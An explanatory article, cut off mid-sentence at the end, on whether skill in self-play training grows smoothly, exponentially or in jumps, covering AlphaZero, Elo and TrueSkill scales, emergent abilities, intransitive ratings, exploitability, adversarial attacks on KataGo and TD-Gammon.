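# Is progress in self-play training smooth, exponential or discontinuous?

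## What is self-play training, and what shapes can its progress take?

Self-play is a way of training an AI system on experience it generates itself, either by playing games against copies of itself or by inventing tasks and trying to solve them. In the 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used it to reach the level of world-class human tournament players. Self-play became widely known in 2017, when DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. Both programs started with random moves and became stronger than the best humans at Go, and AlphaZero did the same at chess and shogi (Japanese chess). More recently, researchers have applied self-play to language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can write and solve their own exercises.

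People disagree about how skill grows during self-play training. Some describe a steady rise, some an explosive one, and others long plateaus followed by sudden jumps. Much of the disagreement is about words, because people measure skill in different units, plot it against different variables, and use "exponential" for curves that bend in opposite directions.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero is a good worked example because one program learned three games from only their rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, built it around a single neural network. The network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, along with a number v between −1 and +1 that estimates how the game will end. Its parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

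Before each move the program runs a tree search. In training this means 800 simulations, each of which walks from the current position down a tree of possible continuations. At every position on the way it follows the move with the highest value of

Q + b × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result the search has found so far after that move, P is the network's probability for it, N counts the visits to the position, n counts the visits to the move, and b is a constant. An untried move has n = 0, so its bonus is large, especially if the network gave it a high probability. As the move gets more visits, the bonus shrinks and Q has more influence on the choice. When the walk reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program includes that value in the averages of all the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program calculates the share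 of visits that went to each move from the current position. These shares, written π, are an improved version of the network's probabilities.

AlphaZero picks its moves from π, for both sides, until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Every position of the game then becomes a training example with two labels, π and z. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters θ so as to reduce

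l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in predicting the result. The second falls as the network's raw probabilities p come closer to the search's π, and the third keeps the parameters small. The updated network then plays the next games, with its search starting from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

The loop improves the network because the search nearly always finds better moves than the network would choose alone, and the network learns to copy them. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper on AlphaGo Zero, calls the search a "policy improvement operator", a policy being a rule for choosing moves. In the paper's final ratings, the trained network scored 3,055 points without search and 5,185 with it, which gives a rough idea of how much the search improves play.

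Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo during a sabbatical, tried a weaker training target. He still used search to choose moves, but trained the network to imitate only the winning side's moves, and progress stalled. According to the study cards for Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a hundred games between equal players contain about 30,000 moves, and perhaps one of those games was decided by a move that was really better, so the other moves add only noise. Using the search results as the target instead gives the network a correction at every position. Search during training is useful but not necessary, since Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a Go program by self-play for five months without it.

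In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) points out that a self-play learner always faces an opponent exactly as good as itself, so its lessons run from easy to hard without anyone having to sort them. He credits this ordering for AlphaGo Zero needing only days of training, when its predecessor, which had also studied human games, needed weeks or months. If he is right, the design would lead one to expect improvement in small steps. But he also warns in the same chapter that self-play easily goes wrong, because too little exploration or overly large updates can make training cycle or diverge.

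### The same loop with a language model

A language model has no opponent as it would in a board game, so self-play needs another source of tasks and another way to judge the answers. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves the tasks. As proposer, it writes a small computer program and an input. Python runs the program, discards tasks that fail, and records the true output. As solver, the model sees two of the three pieces (program, input, output) and must supply the missing one, and Python checks the answer.

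The solver's reward is simple, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with deductions for bad formatting. The proposer's reward depends on how the solver fares over several attempts:

reward = 0 if the success rate is 0 or 1; otherwise reward = 1 − success rate

Suppose the solver attempts each task eight times. The proposer gets no reward for a task the solver always or never solves, 0.5 for one it solves four times, and 0.875 for one it solves once. The formula therefore favours tasks the model can barely solve, and these get harder as the solver improves. Both roles then learn from their rewards, and the updated model proposes the next batch.

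Zhao and colleagues' method clearly resembles AlphaZero, but two differences affect any comparison of their progress curves. AlphaZero starts from random parameters, whereas Zhao and colleagues start from a model already trained on a great deal of human text and code, so their curve starts at a higher level of ability. Their method also has no tree search to produce a better answer at each step. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could not get tree search to work for its reasoning model R1. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast cards, one obstacle is that a Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, while the possible next thoughts in an argument are practically unlimited. Another is that it is much harder to judge whether half an argument will succeed than whether half a game will.

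### Putting a number on skill

A language model can sit a fixed test. A game player's results depend on who sits opposite, and the usual answer is the Elo rating, which comes from human chess. A rating program takes the results of many matches and finds the set of numbers that fits them best. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the formula for the expected score of player i against player j, where a win counts 1 and a draw one half:

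E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rj − ri)/400))

Only the difference between the ratings enters. Behind the formula stands an older model of contests, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive number for playing strength and says that player i's expected score is i's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. The rating is that strength on a logarithmic scale:

r = 400 log10(strength)

So a 400-point lead means ten times the playing strength. A 200-point lead means about 3.2 times the strength and an expected score of 3.2/4.2, or 76%.

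Ratings can be checked against real matches. Silver and colleagues rated AlphaGo Zero at 5,185 and AlphaGo Master, a similar program that also used human games, at 4,858. That 327-point gap predicts a score of 87% for AlphaGo Zero. When the two played a hundred games under longer time limits, AlphaGo Zero won 89.

The zero point of the Elo scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every rating does not change any predictions. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021), which studied the board game Hex, set zero at perfect play, so all its imperfect players have negative ratings. A rise from 1,000 to 2,000 points therefore does not mean that skill has doubled in any useful sense. Elo also assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C.

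### The candidate shapes

The table gives one invented example of each shape that people report. The numbers show skill, in arbitrary units, at six equally spaced checkpoints, which are saved copies of the system that researchers can test later. The letter t is the checkpoint number.

| Shape | Formula in this example | t=1 | t=2 | t=3 | t=4 | t=5 | t=6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 100t | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
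| Logarithmic curve | 100 + 100 log2(t) | 100 | 200 | 258 | 300 | 332 | 358 |
| Power law | 100 × t^0.5 | 100 | 141 | 173 | 200 | 224 | 245 |
| Exponential growth | 100 × 2^(t−1) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,200 |
| Exponential convergence | 600 − 500 × 0.5^(t−1) | 100 | 350 | 475 | 538 | 569 | 584 |
| Sigmoid | 600 / (1 + e^(−2(t−3.5))) | 4 | 28 | 161 | 439 | 572 | 596 |
| Plateau | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
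| Jump | 100 + 10t, plus 300 from t=4 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 440 | 450 | 460 |

A logarithmic curve adds the same amount each time t doubles (100, 200 and 300 at the first, second and fourth checkpoints). A power law multiplies skill by the same factor each time t doubles, here by 1.41. A power law with an exponent above 1 speeds up, and people often call it exponential, but exponential growth requires skill to multiply by the same factor in every period of equal length. Changing the units can move a record from one row of the table to another. For instance, a logarithmic curve in Elo is a power law in playing strength.

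"Exponential" is the most confusing term, because a system that "improves exponentially" could be making larger and larger gains or smaller and smaller ones. In exponential growth the gains get larger, in the table by 100, 200, 400 and so on. In exponential convergence the distance to a limit shrinks by the same factor in each equal period, which produces shrinking gains such as 250, 125 and then about 62.

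Jones correctly uses "exponential" for both growth and decay, but not for the rise in skill during training. The compute (number of arithmetic operations) needed to train a perfect Hex player grows exponentially with board size, by a factor of seven for each step up. The error of his forecasts for large boards decays exponentially as he adds results from small ones. He also describes compute as exponential in the desired performance, which means that skill grows logarithmically with compute, gaining a fixed number of Elo points for each tenfold increase.

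A sigmoid contains both patterns. It grows almost exponentially at first (4, 28, 161), and later its distance from the limit of 600 shrinks in the same proportions (161, 28, 4). The first three checkpoints alone would therefore suggest that progress is accelerating, while the later ones alone would suggest that it is levelling off.

A plateau is a stretch of training in which measured skill does not rise by more than measurement error. At low skill, it may mean that training has not yet begun to work. A plateau at high skill may mean that the player has nothing left to learn, though the curve alone cannot show this. Neumann and Gros settled the question for Connect Four by matching their programs against a solver that plays perfectly, and on the plateau the programs came within ten Elo points of the solver.

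### What "discontinuous" can mean

In mathematics, a curve is discontinuous at a point if its values do not approach its value at that point as one gets closer to it. Testing for this would require measurements at ever smaller distances, but a finite set of checkpoints has a smallest distance. Between any two neighbouring checkpoints, a steep unbroken line and a flat line with a break in it both fit the data. More frequent testing narrows the gap but cannot close it, because training moves in separate updates (700,000 of them in the case of AlphaZero), and there is no intermediate system to test between one update and the next.

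So "discontinuous" progress can only mean something weaker, that progress contains a jump. A jump is a gain much larger than the earlier curve predicts, within a small part of the record. In the last row of the table, skill at first rises by 10 units per checkpoint, which predicts 140 at the fourth checkpoint, but the measured value is 440. Jones looked for something similar, "spikes" in performance, which he thought might mark when a model had found some key insight.

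The terms "much larger" and "small part" in the definition are open to argument, and how they apply depends partly on the spacing of the checkpoints. The sigmoid in the table gains 278 units between the third and fourth checkpoints, almost as much as the jump's 310, so the two are hard to tell apart with only six checkpoints. Three more checkpoints in that gap would distinguish them, because the sigmoid would pass through about 227, 300 and 373, while the row with the jump would stay below 140 until just before the fourth checkpoint. Jones saved at most 21 snapshots per run and spaced them further apart as compute increased, so the late gaps in his record cover far more training than the early ones.

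Small steps can also come from the training procedure. In each iteration, AlphaGo Zero generated games and trained a new network on them. The new network took over generating games only if it scored 55% against the current one, which corresponds to a lead of 35 Elo points. The strength of the network generating the games therefore rose in steps, regardless of whether the underlying learning was smooth. AlphaZero dropped this rule and always generated games with the latest parameters.

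### Three records of progress

The word "progress" covers three different records, and a shape found in one of them need not appear in the others.

One way to measure progress is to rate each checkpoint of a single training run, from start to finish. The horizontal axis can then be training steps, games or hours. AlphaZero's chess run took 700,000 steps, 44 million games and nine hours, but the ratio between these units changes from one run to the next. In the 2017 preprint, AlphaZero's Go run overtook AlphaGo Lee, the program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, after 165,000 steps and 8 hours. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, puts the crossing at 74,000 steps and 30 hours. That is fewer than half the steps but almost four times the hours, so which run learned faster depends on the axis.

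Compute is the fairest axis for comparing systems of different sizes, though researchers have to decide what to count. Neumann and Gros multiply the number of training steps by the new positions needed for each step, the search simulations per move and the compute for one pass through the network. They leave out the compute for the training steps themselves, which is small compared with the roughly 2,000 passes that generate the data for each step. Chance also affects each run, because random numbers set the starting parameters and many of the moves. A seed fixes those numbers, so repeating the training with several seeds shows how much of a curve is due to chance. Neumann and Gros used six seeds, and the AlphaZero team found similar performance in all of its independent runs.

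The second record compares many training runs that use increasing amounts of compute. Jones trained about 200 Hex models of different sizes and took the best rating that any of them reached at each amount of compute. The line through these points is the compute frontier. It doesn't trace the progress of any single system, because a small network is best at low compute and a larger one is best at higher compute. Jones found that single runs followed a rough sigmoid, while the frontier started flat, rose in a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, and flattened again at perfect play. A frontier also applies to only one training recipe. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang credits KataGo, an open-source Go program from 2020, with cutting the compute needed to train a very strong player by a factor of 40, and a change like that shifts the whole frontier.

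The third record lists the best published systems by date. For DeepMind's Go programs, it starts with AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in October 2015 and was later rated 3,144. AlphaGo Lee followed in March 2016 (3,739), AlphaGo Master in January 2017 (4,858) and AlphaGo Zero later that year (5,185). Nearly everything changed between these dates, including the network, the search, the hardware and the use of human games. The rating gains between systems also depend on when DeepMind chose to rate and publish them. AlphaGo Zero's strongest version started from random moves and played 29 million games over 40 days of training, but this record shows it as a single point.

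## How does the measure of skill change the shape of the curve?

The same training record can look steady, explosive, sudden or slow, depending on the choice of axes. Suppose an agent has an Elo rating of 0 after the first unit of training compute and gains 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute, roughly the slope of Jones's compute frontier for Hex. Win rates here ignore draws.

| Compute | Elo rating | Playing strength | Win rate against a player rated 1,000 | Win rate against a player rated 2,000 | Day reached at one unit of compute a day | Day reached if the daily rate doubles every month |
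|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3% | 0.001% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 500 | 18 | 5% | 0.02% | 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 316 | 50% | 0.3% | 100 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 1,500 | 5,623 | 95% | 5% | 1,000 | 138 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 99.7% | 50% | 10,000 | 236 |

The ratings form a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis. Playing strength multiplies by 10^(500/400), or about 18, from each row to the next, so its growth is exponential if the rows are treated as equal periods of time. Strength follows a power law in compute with an exponent of 500/400, or 1.25, close to the exponent of about 1.3 that Neumann and Gros get from Jones's results.

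The win rate against the player rated 1,000 seems to jump. It rises from 5% to 95% in two rows and hardly changes before or after, although the agent gains rating points at the same pace throughout. One extra rating point adds about 0.14 percentage points to the win rate near an even match, but only about one eightieth as much when the win rate is 0.3%. Against an opponent rated 2,000, the rise comes at the end of the record, so someone who tested the agent only against that opponent would see almost no progress for three rows and then a sharp increase.

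With a constant supply of compute, each gain of 500 points takes ten times as long as the one before, and the last takes almost 25 years. If the daily supply doubles every month, the same gains take 8, 43, 86 and 98 days, and the interval settles at about 100 days. From then on, the rating rises in a straight line over time and playing strength grows exponentially. The same total compute produces the same rating in both cases, so the exponential growth comes entirely from the growing supply.

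### TrueSkill and the fast start of OpenAI Five

The choice of scale also affects records of real training runs. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions at the team video game Dota 2 in 2019, improved very quickly at the start of its training run. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this in TrueSkill, a rating system related to Elo. TrueSkill stores an estimate of each player's skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. After a game, the winner's estimate rises and the loser's falls, and each changes more if the result was surprising or that estimate was uncertain.

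On OpenAI's version of the scale, random play has a rating of 0, and a player with a lead of about 8.3 points wins 80% of games. On the Elo scale, the same win rate requires a lead of 241 points. OpenAI rated a new version of the system by having it play 750 games against reference agents of similar skill, whose ratings stayed fixed.

Berner and colleagues suspect that the rapid early rise to 200 points is due to the rating scale, since learning to beat bad players consistently is easier. A rating of 200 is 24 steps up a ladder on which each player beats the one below in 80% of games, and the bottom steps are easy to climb. OpenAI's hand-written script, which could beat beginners but not amateurs, was rated about 105, and the version that beat the world champions was rated 254. So about 40% of the rating gain from random play to that version lies below the level of an amateur.

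This is speculation, and they report no test of it, but changing the units shows how much the curve's shape depends on the scale. A lead of 8.3 points means an 80% win rate, or odds of four to one, so every 8.3 points multiply playing strength by about four. By this rough conversion, the last 54 points multiplied OpenAI Five's strength by about 8,000. On a plot of playing strength, the fast start would disappear and nearly all the growth would come at the end.

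### Do all-or-nothing scores create jumps?

Researchers often mark a language model's answers as either right or wrong, and on some of these tests small models score close to zero while large ones do well. Researchers call these skills "emergent abilities", meaning abilities that nobody could have predicted by extending the trend from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the apparent jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers.

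Their argument starts with tokens, the pieces of text (such as digits or parts of words) that a language model writes one at a time. Suppose the probability p of getting one token right rises smoothly with the number of parameters N:

p = exp(−(N/c)^α)

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so p approaches 1 as N grows. If the answer has L tokens and only a perfect answer counts, the model's accuracy is about p^L. If the score is the number of wrong tokens, its expected value is about L(1 − p). Both formulas use the same p for every token, and the first also treats errors as independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent, but the resulting curves still resemble the published ones.

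Suppose an answer has five tokens, and p, the chance of getting each one right, rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 points. The expected number of wrong tokens falls in equal steps from 2.5 to 0.5, but accuracy, which requires every token to be right, rises from 3% to 8%, 17%, 33% and then 59%. With longer answers, the rise comes later and is steeper. For twenty tokens, accuracy is only 1.2% when p is 80%, but 12% at 90% and 82% at 99%.

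Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by having four models from the GPT-3 family, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. Accuracy on long answers rose sharply with model size, but the number of wrong tokens in the same outputs fell smoothly. The researchers also generated more test questions, because a small success rate can show up as zero on a short test, and found that even the smallest model did better than chance.

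They then turned to BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in a set hand-labelled by another researcher appeared under just two scores, both all-or-nothing. They also produced apparent jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score. They knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

These comparisons are all between models of different sizes, none of which learned by self-play, but the same arithmetic applies to any record. A claim that a program "became superhuman" on a certain day uses this kind of score. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the mechanism in its simplest form. A hidden score z rises with the model's scale s as z = a log s + b, and the test result is 1 if z is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. The invented agent fits this formula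 exactly, with compute as s, a = 500 and b = 0. If the threshold is a rating of 1,000, the test result jumps from 0 to 1 at 100 units of compute.

An obvious reply is that some thresholds matter in themselves. A sum with four of its five digits right is still wrong, and a program that nearly beats the champion has lost the match. Anyone who relies on the answers cares about accuracy, and accuracy does rise steeply. Schaeffer and colleagues can accept this, since their own formula produces the steep rise, but they deny that the rise is unpredictable. The practical question is therefore whether researchers could have used a smoother score to predict the steep rise before it began. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully rule out emergence.

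Later studies looked for jumps that remain when performance is measured with continuous scores, and some found them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) examined checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous scores. These were the probability of the correct choice and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the options. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. On all three measures, performance began to improve only once the model's general error in predicting text had fallen below a certain level. This is good evidence that the turning point is real, but it is a change in the curve's slope from flat to rising, which is less than a jump.

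*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) studied small models that were learning to add and differed only in their random seed. The runs fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, the model's largest error on any single token of the answer. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. Thresholds alone don't easily explain either result, though both come from small models.

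The 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* says that progress on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script, is still discontinuous under continuous scores. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for jumps, which divides the total range of results by the size of a typical step. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have a range of 85 points and a typical step of 10. The result, 8.5, is below the cut-off for emergence, although the rise from 20% to 90% looks like a jump. The criticism is fair, but it does not affect the 92% figure, which came from the labels made by hand.

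The dispute is still open. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents emergent abilities as a real finding whose suddenness others have contested. Schaeffer and colleagues have shown that an all-or-nothing score can make smooth progress look like a jump, and the later studies have shown that such scoring does not produce every jump. Elo, which measures the skill of game-playing systems, is a continuous scale, so a sudden gain in Elo needs an explanation other than all-or-nothing scoring.

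### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Elo ranks all players on a single scale, but some sets of players can't be ranked accurately that way. Suppose A beats B in 80% of games, B beats C in 80%, and C beats A in 80%. This rock-paper-scissors pattern is called intransitivity. If all pairs play equally often, each player wins half its games overall, so Elo gives all three the same rating. Equal ratings predict a 50% win rate in every pairing, although one player actually wins 80% of the games. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) states that Elo has no predictive power in games like rock-paper-scissors.

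Ratings can also change when no player has learned anything. Suppose nine exact copies of B join the pool and every pair of players meets equally often. A now plays B or one of its copies, which it usually beats, ten times as often as it plays C. The best-fitting ratings put A 174 points above the B players and C 174 points below them. A's lead of 349 points over C predicts that A will win 88% of their games, but it loses 80% of them.

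*Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019), a study of simulated football teams, makes the same point using rock-paper-scissors, where a rock player's rating rises as more scissors players join. The paper also reports a cycle among three of the simulated teams. Team A won or drew 59.7% of its games against B, and B won or drew 71.1% against C, but the three did not form a simple ranking.

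Balduzzi and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, proposed multidimensional Elo as one of two remedies. It gives each player extra numbers that describe its style, and predicts results from both the ratings and how the styles match up, so it can represent a cycle. However, *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that someone can still manipulate the ratings by adding copies of a player.

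Their other remedy, Nash averaging, does solve the problem of copies. It uses a game in which two people each pick a player from the pool and score according to how their picks do against each other. An equilibrium of this game is a mix of picks that no other mix can beat on average. If there are several, Nash averaging chooses the most evenly spread one. It then rates every player by its average result against that mix. In the example, A, B and C each get a third of the weight. With ten copies of B, the copies share B's third, and A still wins half its games against the mix.

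Changing how results are averaged can also change the conclusion. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied Nash averaging to published results on Atari video games, human performance tied with the best programs of the time, which suggested to them that no program had yet achieved better-than-human performance. However, the equilibrium may put all its weight on a few tasks or opponents, and *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that this can leave most of the available data unused.

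### Where the cycles are

How much this matters depends on how common cycles are among the players being rated. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, suggest that the strategies of most games people enjoy form a spinning top. Its height is general strength, and its width is the number of cycles among strategies of about that strength. The top is narrow at the bottom, where strategies lose to nearly everything, and wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in circles. It narrows again towards perfect play.

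"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that very long cycles exist. A game is "n-bit communicative" if each player can send the other n bits of information through its moves while either player can still win. In such a game, players can use their opening moves to signal which strategies they are following, then steer the game to a prearranged result. About 2^n strategies can therefore produce any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all of them. Noughts and crosses allows 5.58 bits, enough for any pattern among 47 strategies. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies.

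These strategies are weak and very artificial, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, and the theorem does not prove that games have the shape of a spinning top. Their evidence for that shape comes from measurements of nine games. They find the group of strategies that makes up the equilibrium mix, remove it, and repeat the process with the remaining strategies. The order of removal gives the height, and the size of each group gives the width.

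*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found this shape in chess, under two measures of strength, and *JiangJun* (2023) found it in more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform. In the Xiangqi data, intransitivity was strongest in the middle of the rating range.

If this picture is right, a self-play rating is least reliable in the middle of training and more reliable near the highest skill levels. It would also explain why training against a varied population of opponents helps, since a learner with only one opponent can keep cycling through strategies without improving.

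### Ratings from a run's own checkpoints

A rating can keep rising even when a training run cycles through the same strategies. Suppose that successive checkpoints play like scissors, rock, paper, scissors and so on, and that each beats the one before it in 80% of games. Rating each checkpoint only against its predecessor would show a gain of 241 Elo points every time. After thirty steps, the rating would have risen by more than 7,200 points, although the system would play exactly as it did at the start. Matches between all the checkpoints would reveal the lack of progress, because their ratings would come out equal.

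Real self-play can circle like this. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, each side in the simplest form of self-play repeatedly adjusts its strategy to do better against the other's current one. *GARIP* (Savcı, 2026) describes the standard result that the two strategies then orbit the equilibrium without reaching it, although their average over time converges. The paper compares several ways of damping the orbit by pulling the learner towards an earlier or average version of itself. Its own method helped only in games where simple self-play cycled.

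Inflation more often comes from the choice of opponents. A run's checkpoints share a history and often a style, so they resemble the ten copies of B in the earlier example. A new checkpoint that has learned to beat that style gains rating points even if it hasn't improved against other opponents. OpenAI's pool of 83 reference agents for Dota 2 came mostly from OpenAI Five's own training history. OpenAI also avoided matches between agents more than 10 TrueSkill points apart.

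Berner and colleagues warn of "metric inflation" for another reason. The game and the system's controls changed during training, but all the rating games used the final version. Older agents, unlike newer ones, hadn't trained on that version and met unfamiliar rules and heroes, so the published curve makes them look worse than they were. Berner and colleagues think this contributes to a bend late in the curve, when they gave the system a new action and moved to a major new version of the game.

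Matches against opponents from outside the training can show how much of a measured rise in skill is real. OpenAI Five also improved against professional teams, so inflation cannot explain all of its progress. Jones's best Hex agents reliably matched a program that plays perfectly. Such matches confirm the height of the curve at a few points but reveal much less about its shape between them.

### What exploitability measures

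Even a rating from a large and varied pool is an average over the opponents in it. Exploitability asks about the worst case. For a fixed strategy π, it is

exploitability(π) = max over π′ of u(π′, π) − v

Here u(π′, π) is the average payoff that an opponent playing π′ gets against π, and v is the payoff that opponent would get if both sides played perfectly. The maximum is over all strategies π′ the opponent could play. If a strategy has an exploitability of zero, no opponent can average more than v against it.

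In rock-paper-scissors, players with the same Elo rating can differ in exploitability. If a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, the game's value v is 0. A player who always chooses rock loses every game to paper and has an exploitability of 1. A player who chooses at random with equal probabilities has an exploitability of 0. One who plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each loses an average of 0.25 per game to paper, and so has an exploitability of 0.25. Against a pool with equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, all three of these players break even on average and receive the same Elo rating.

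Savcı's experiments include a case where comparing a learner with its own past would mislead in the same way. When the pull towards the average was too strong, the current strategy came to match the average of its past versions almost perfectly, which would suggest that the learner had converged, but its exploitability was stuck at about 0.1. With a weaker pull, the learner approached perfect play in every game he tried. Progress was slow in the larger games, where the remaining gap shrank roughly as t^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many updates.

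Savcı could calculate exploitability exactly because the games were small. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so nobody can search all possible opponents. Researchers instead train one opponent to beat a frozen copy of the player and measure how well it does. The result is a lower limit on the player's exploitability, since a better opponent might do better. If the opponent fails, the player may have no serious weakness, or the training may have failed to find it.

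*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test on the agents with the highest Elo rating from each of several training methods. For one method, in which the two players learned independently, the trained exploiters succeeded 96% of the time against one side and 91% against the other. An agent with its method's highest rating could therefore still be vulnerable to an opponent trained to exploit it. Training against a population of opponents seemed to help.

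### How adversaries beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) ran a test of this kind on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, by training an adversary to beat a frozen copy of it. The training resembled AlphaZero's, except that the adversary learned only from its own moves, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started from random parameters and played against successively stronger versions of KataGo, moving through later and later checkpoints and then to the final network with more and more search. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but had no direct access to its parameters.

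The researchers' first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A simple rule about passing stopped it completely, so they trained another against the protected version. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. It won 95.7% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 search simulations per move, a setting at which the researchers estimate KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo used ten million simulations per move, the adversary still won 72%. Training the adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

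The adversary is not good at Go. Human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, who beat amateurs. In one series the adversary won 97.3% of its games against an unprotected KataGo. A rating based on those games alone would put it 623 Elo points above KataGo, while one based on games against amateurs would put it far below.

This cycle is a problem for the idea that cycles fade away near the top. In the strict version of the spinning-top model, every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one, so a cycle must lie within a single layer. This one would put KataGo in the same layer as the amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues might answer that hardly anyone would play like the adversary by accident, but humans can also exploit the weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of his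 games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

KataGo's rating still predicts its results against ordinary opponents well, but it is little help in judging how vulnerability changes during training. Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary against earlier checkpoints. A version that worked against the final network also worked against one from about a quarter of the way through training, but not against an even earlier one. An attack on the earliest network did poorly against the two later ones. The checkpoints seem to have had different weaknesses, so steady gains in strength did not simply remove one weakness after another.

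KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of the self-play games from positions that contained the ring attack. The existing adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved network at 4,096 simulations per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* One was a later KataGo network that had practised on such positions for longer. A newly trained adversary used a different trick to win 91% of games against it at 512 simulations per move. Another was a different type of neural network, which did not remove the weakness either. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the likely cause, because a program has little incentive to explore unfamiliar positions when its opponent plays the same way it does.

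The third defence came closest to an arms race. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained the Go program against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved program. With at least a modest amount of search, each new version of the program could usually beat all the adversaries it had faced so far, which would look like steady progress on an internal ladder. But a new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the final program's compute, won 81% of its games against that program when the program used 512 simulations per move. The defence helped somewhat, since the program became harder to beat when it searched more deeply, but the last adversary of the nine rounds still won 42% of games when the program used 65,536 simulations per move.

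## What do training runs in games show?

The best-known self-play runs mostly show a steep early rise followed by slower and slower gains, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the famous plots. Researchers tend to publish the curve as an image and state ratings for only a few points in training. In some cases they also changed the training setup during the run.

### TD-Gammon: the first few thousand games

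The oldest of these records uses the number of self-play games as its horizontal axis. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, describes a neural network that looks at a backgammon position and estimates how the game will end. During training it scores every legal move and plays the best one, for both sides. After each move, the training rule compares the new estimate with the previous one and adjusts the network's weights w:

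w[t+1] − w[t] = α × (Y[t+1] − Y[t]) × Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y[k], summed over k = 1 to t

Y[t] is the estimate at move t, and α sets the size of the adjustment. ∇Y[k] is the direction to move the weights to raise the estimate for position k. The constant λ, between 0 and 1, controls how far back a correction reaches. At 0 the correction applies only to the latest estimate, and at 1 it applies equally to all the earlier ones. When the game ends, the actual result replaces Y[t+1].

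The network started with random moves, so its first games lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in games between humans. Within a few thousand games it had learned to hit the opponent's exposed pieces, protect its own and build blocking positions, and it played better than a typical human beginner. Learning more sophisticated ideas took several tens of thousands of games. The best network without hand-designed inputs reached a strong intermediate level after 200,000 games, so going from random play to better than a beginner took only a few percent of the training.

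Backgammon was a favourable case for smooth learning. Tesauro found that the program improved quickly at the start because everything it learned early was linear, meaning that a feature such as an exposed piece has the same value wherever the other pieces stand. Networks tend to learn linear rules first, and in backgammon those rules are enough for decent play. He guessed that they would be much less useful in chess and Go, where the value of a piece depends more on its neighbours. He also thought the dice helped, because they expose the program to varied positions and ensure that even random games end. They also make the chance of winning change only slightly when the position changes slightly.

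The later versions seem to show a steady approach to the best human players:

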